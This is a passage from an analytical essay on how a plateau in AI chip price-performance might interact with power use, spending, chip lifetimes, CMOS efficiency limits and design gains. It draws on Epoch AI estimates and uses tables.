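The trend is uncertain. In the same data, speed per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for GPUs that AI researchers commonly used, and every 2.95 years for GPUs that had the best price-performance when they came out. Over ten years, these rates give 28× and 10.5×. The difference between them is slightly larger than the difference between w = 0.13 and w = 0.53. Epoch AI thinks part of the faster trend for AI research comes from laboratories buying better GPUs, so it prefers a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

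### Power, investment and the life of a chip

The example treats spending and price-performance as independent, but a plateau would also affect spending, partly because of power needs. Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of GPUs used for AI grew 1.28-fold a year from 2010 to 2024, which compounds to nearly 12-fold over a decade. If efficiency also stopped improving in 2032, any further increase in compute would need a proportional increase in power.

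Consider the case where spending grows 1.1× a year, starting with a 6-gigawatt run in 2030:

| | Gain in compute by 2040 | Power in 2040 | Gain in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plateau | 42× | 21 GW | 2.6× |
| Complete plateau | 4.5× | 17 GW | 2.6× |
| Complete plateau, with more spending to compensate | 42× | 150 GW | 24× |

With a fixed budget, the plateau does not raise the power bill, because the developer buys far fewer operations. Power becomes a serious obstacle when the developer tries to make up for the plateau by spending more. The 150 gigawatts in the last row is about a third of average US power generation in 2023.

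It is less clear whether a plateau would encourage or discourage investment. A developer may see less reason to build a larger cluster if its money buys little more compute each year. But a plateau would also remove a reason to wait, since buyers today know that better chips will arrive within a year or two. Lenders likewise know that the chips backing their loans will lose value quickly. If chips stayed competitive for longer, their owners would have more years to earn back the price, which might sustain a level of investment that would be unprofitable today.

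Longer-lived chips would also let companies build up a larger stock. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the useful life of a GPU at about five years, partly because newer hardware makes it obsolete. Suppose that a company spends the same amount on chips every year. The growth of its working stock after the start of a complete plateau depends on how long it keeps them:

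| | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No plateau, chips last five years | 4× | 16× |
| Complete plateau, chips last five years | 1.6× | 1.6× |
| Complete plateau, chips last ten years | 2.6× | 3.2× |

The stock keeps growing for a while even with a five-year life, because new chips replace older and slower ones. If chips last ten years, accumulation makes up for about half, on a log scale, of the growth the company would otherwise lose in the first five years. After that it helps much less. Ten years may be too long, since chips fail and old data centres need repairs.

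Training runs might also get longer. Epoch AI assumed that runs in 2030 would last between two and nine months, with longer runs more likely if hardware and software stopped improving. Lengthening a run from two months to nine would multiply its compute by 4.5, which matches the decade's growth in the table's slowest case. A plateau in hardware alone would justify only a small part of that increase.

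Slower spending growth could also slow improvements in chips, because AI chip sales increasingly fund research into new nodes and packaging. If the market stopped growing, research budgets might stop growing too, and the example would then understate the difference between the high-spending and low-spending cases.

### How efficient chips could become

Even if chips were free, the cost of energy would limit how cheap computation could become. Ho and colleagues calculated that running an H100 at its full 700 watts for five years costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while buying one costs $30,000. If efficiency never improved, free chips would make computation at most 11 times cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre uses 1,700 watts per GPU, which would lower that limit to about five times.

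The team also estimated how efficient chips could become under the current technology, CMOS, in which transistors switch digital signals and lose nearly all the stored energy as heat. The energy for one operation has two main parts:

energy = switches × energy per switch + wires × wire length × capacitance per length × voltage²

The team chose a range for each quantity and repeatedly drew random values from those ranges. For example, an operation on 4-bit numbers might require 30 to 3,000 transistor switches. The lower figure comes from a bare multiplier in which a tenth of the transistors switch each time, and the higher figure allows for control circuits and other overhead.

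The central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. The H100 has no FP4 circuits, so this comparison uses its FP16 efficiency multiplied by 16, which assumes that energy falls with the square of the number of bits. Actual chips gain less than this from using fewer bits. The B200 performs about 9 trillion FP4 operations per joule, so the limit is about 500 times higher. If efficiency grows 28% a year, it would reach the limit in about 2050. The estimate has a standard deviation of roughly a factor of five, but even a limit five times lower would not be reached before the early 2040s.

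That conclusion assumes that engineers can keep shortening wires and lowering voltages. The central estimate averages over wire lengths from 12.5 to 190 nanometres and voltages from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. The industry's 2022 roadmap is close to the pessimistic end of these ranges. It projects a gate pitch of 38 nanometres in 2037, which implies wires about 190 nanometres long. It also projects a voltage of 0.6 volts and no improvement in capacitance.

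With the roadmap's values and 300 switches and 300 wires per operation, the formula gives about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. This is only 27 times the B200's efficiency, and chips would reach it around 2037 at the historical rate of improvement. On these assumptions, efficiency could stop improving within the example's decade unless designers found ways to use fewer switches and wires per operation.

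### Could design and packaging take over?

The best evidence that design could replace scaling is that so many of a modern chip's transistors do something other than arithmetic. Ho and colleagues divided the H100's transistor count by the number of FP16 operations it completes per clock cycle and found about 148,000 transistors per operation. A 16-bit multiplier needs only about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves FP16 arithmetic, that third has about ten times as many transistors as the multipliers need.

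Designers also have more options than they did when nearly all AI chips were similar GPUs. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* lists chips that keep their data in SRAM, whole-wafer chips, chips that compute close to memory, and chips with part of the computation permanently built into their circuits. Each has different bottlenecks, so a single trend line may miss the next large gain. Blackwell roughly doubled performance per dollar without a new node, and TSMC plans packages more than twice as large by 2029. A node that stayed in use for many years would probably also become cheaper.

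But much of this progress has depended on a growing supply of transistors. In FP16, neither Blackwell nor Rubin gained more speed than additional transistors and a faster clock supplied. Larger packages increase speed per chip much more than speed per dollar. Many of the H100's transistors outside its multipliers are needed to store and move the numbers the multipliers use. The alternative designs mostly promise faster inference, and a chip with a finished model built into its circuits could not train a new one.

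Packaging could probably keep raising the speed of a single chip well into the 2030s. Price-performance is harder to sustain, because it depends on making each operation cheaper. Dally's 2024 estimate of a further tenfold gain in efficiency is a rough guide to how far design could go. A complete plateau from 2032 to 2040 would remove a factor of 9.2 in gains. A tenfold gain could make up for all of that if designers saved it until 2032, but they will need to use some of it earlier.

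If design supplies half of the improvement from 2024 to 2032, it will have used up a factor of 3, leaving a factor of about 3.3. Using the rest by 2040 would cut the loss from 9.2-fold to 2.8-fold, the same as a plateau with w = 0.46. This treats gains in energy efficiency as gains per dollar, an assumption that favors design. It would also leave no design gains for the years after 2040, unless designers find improvements that Dally did not count.
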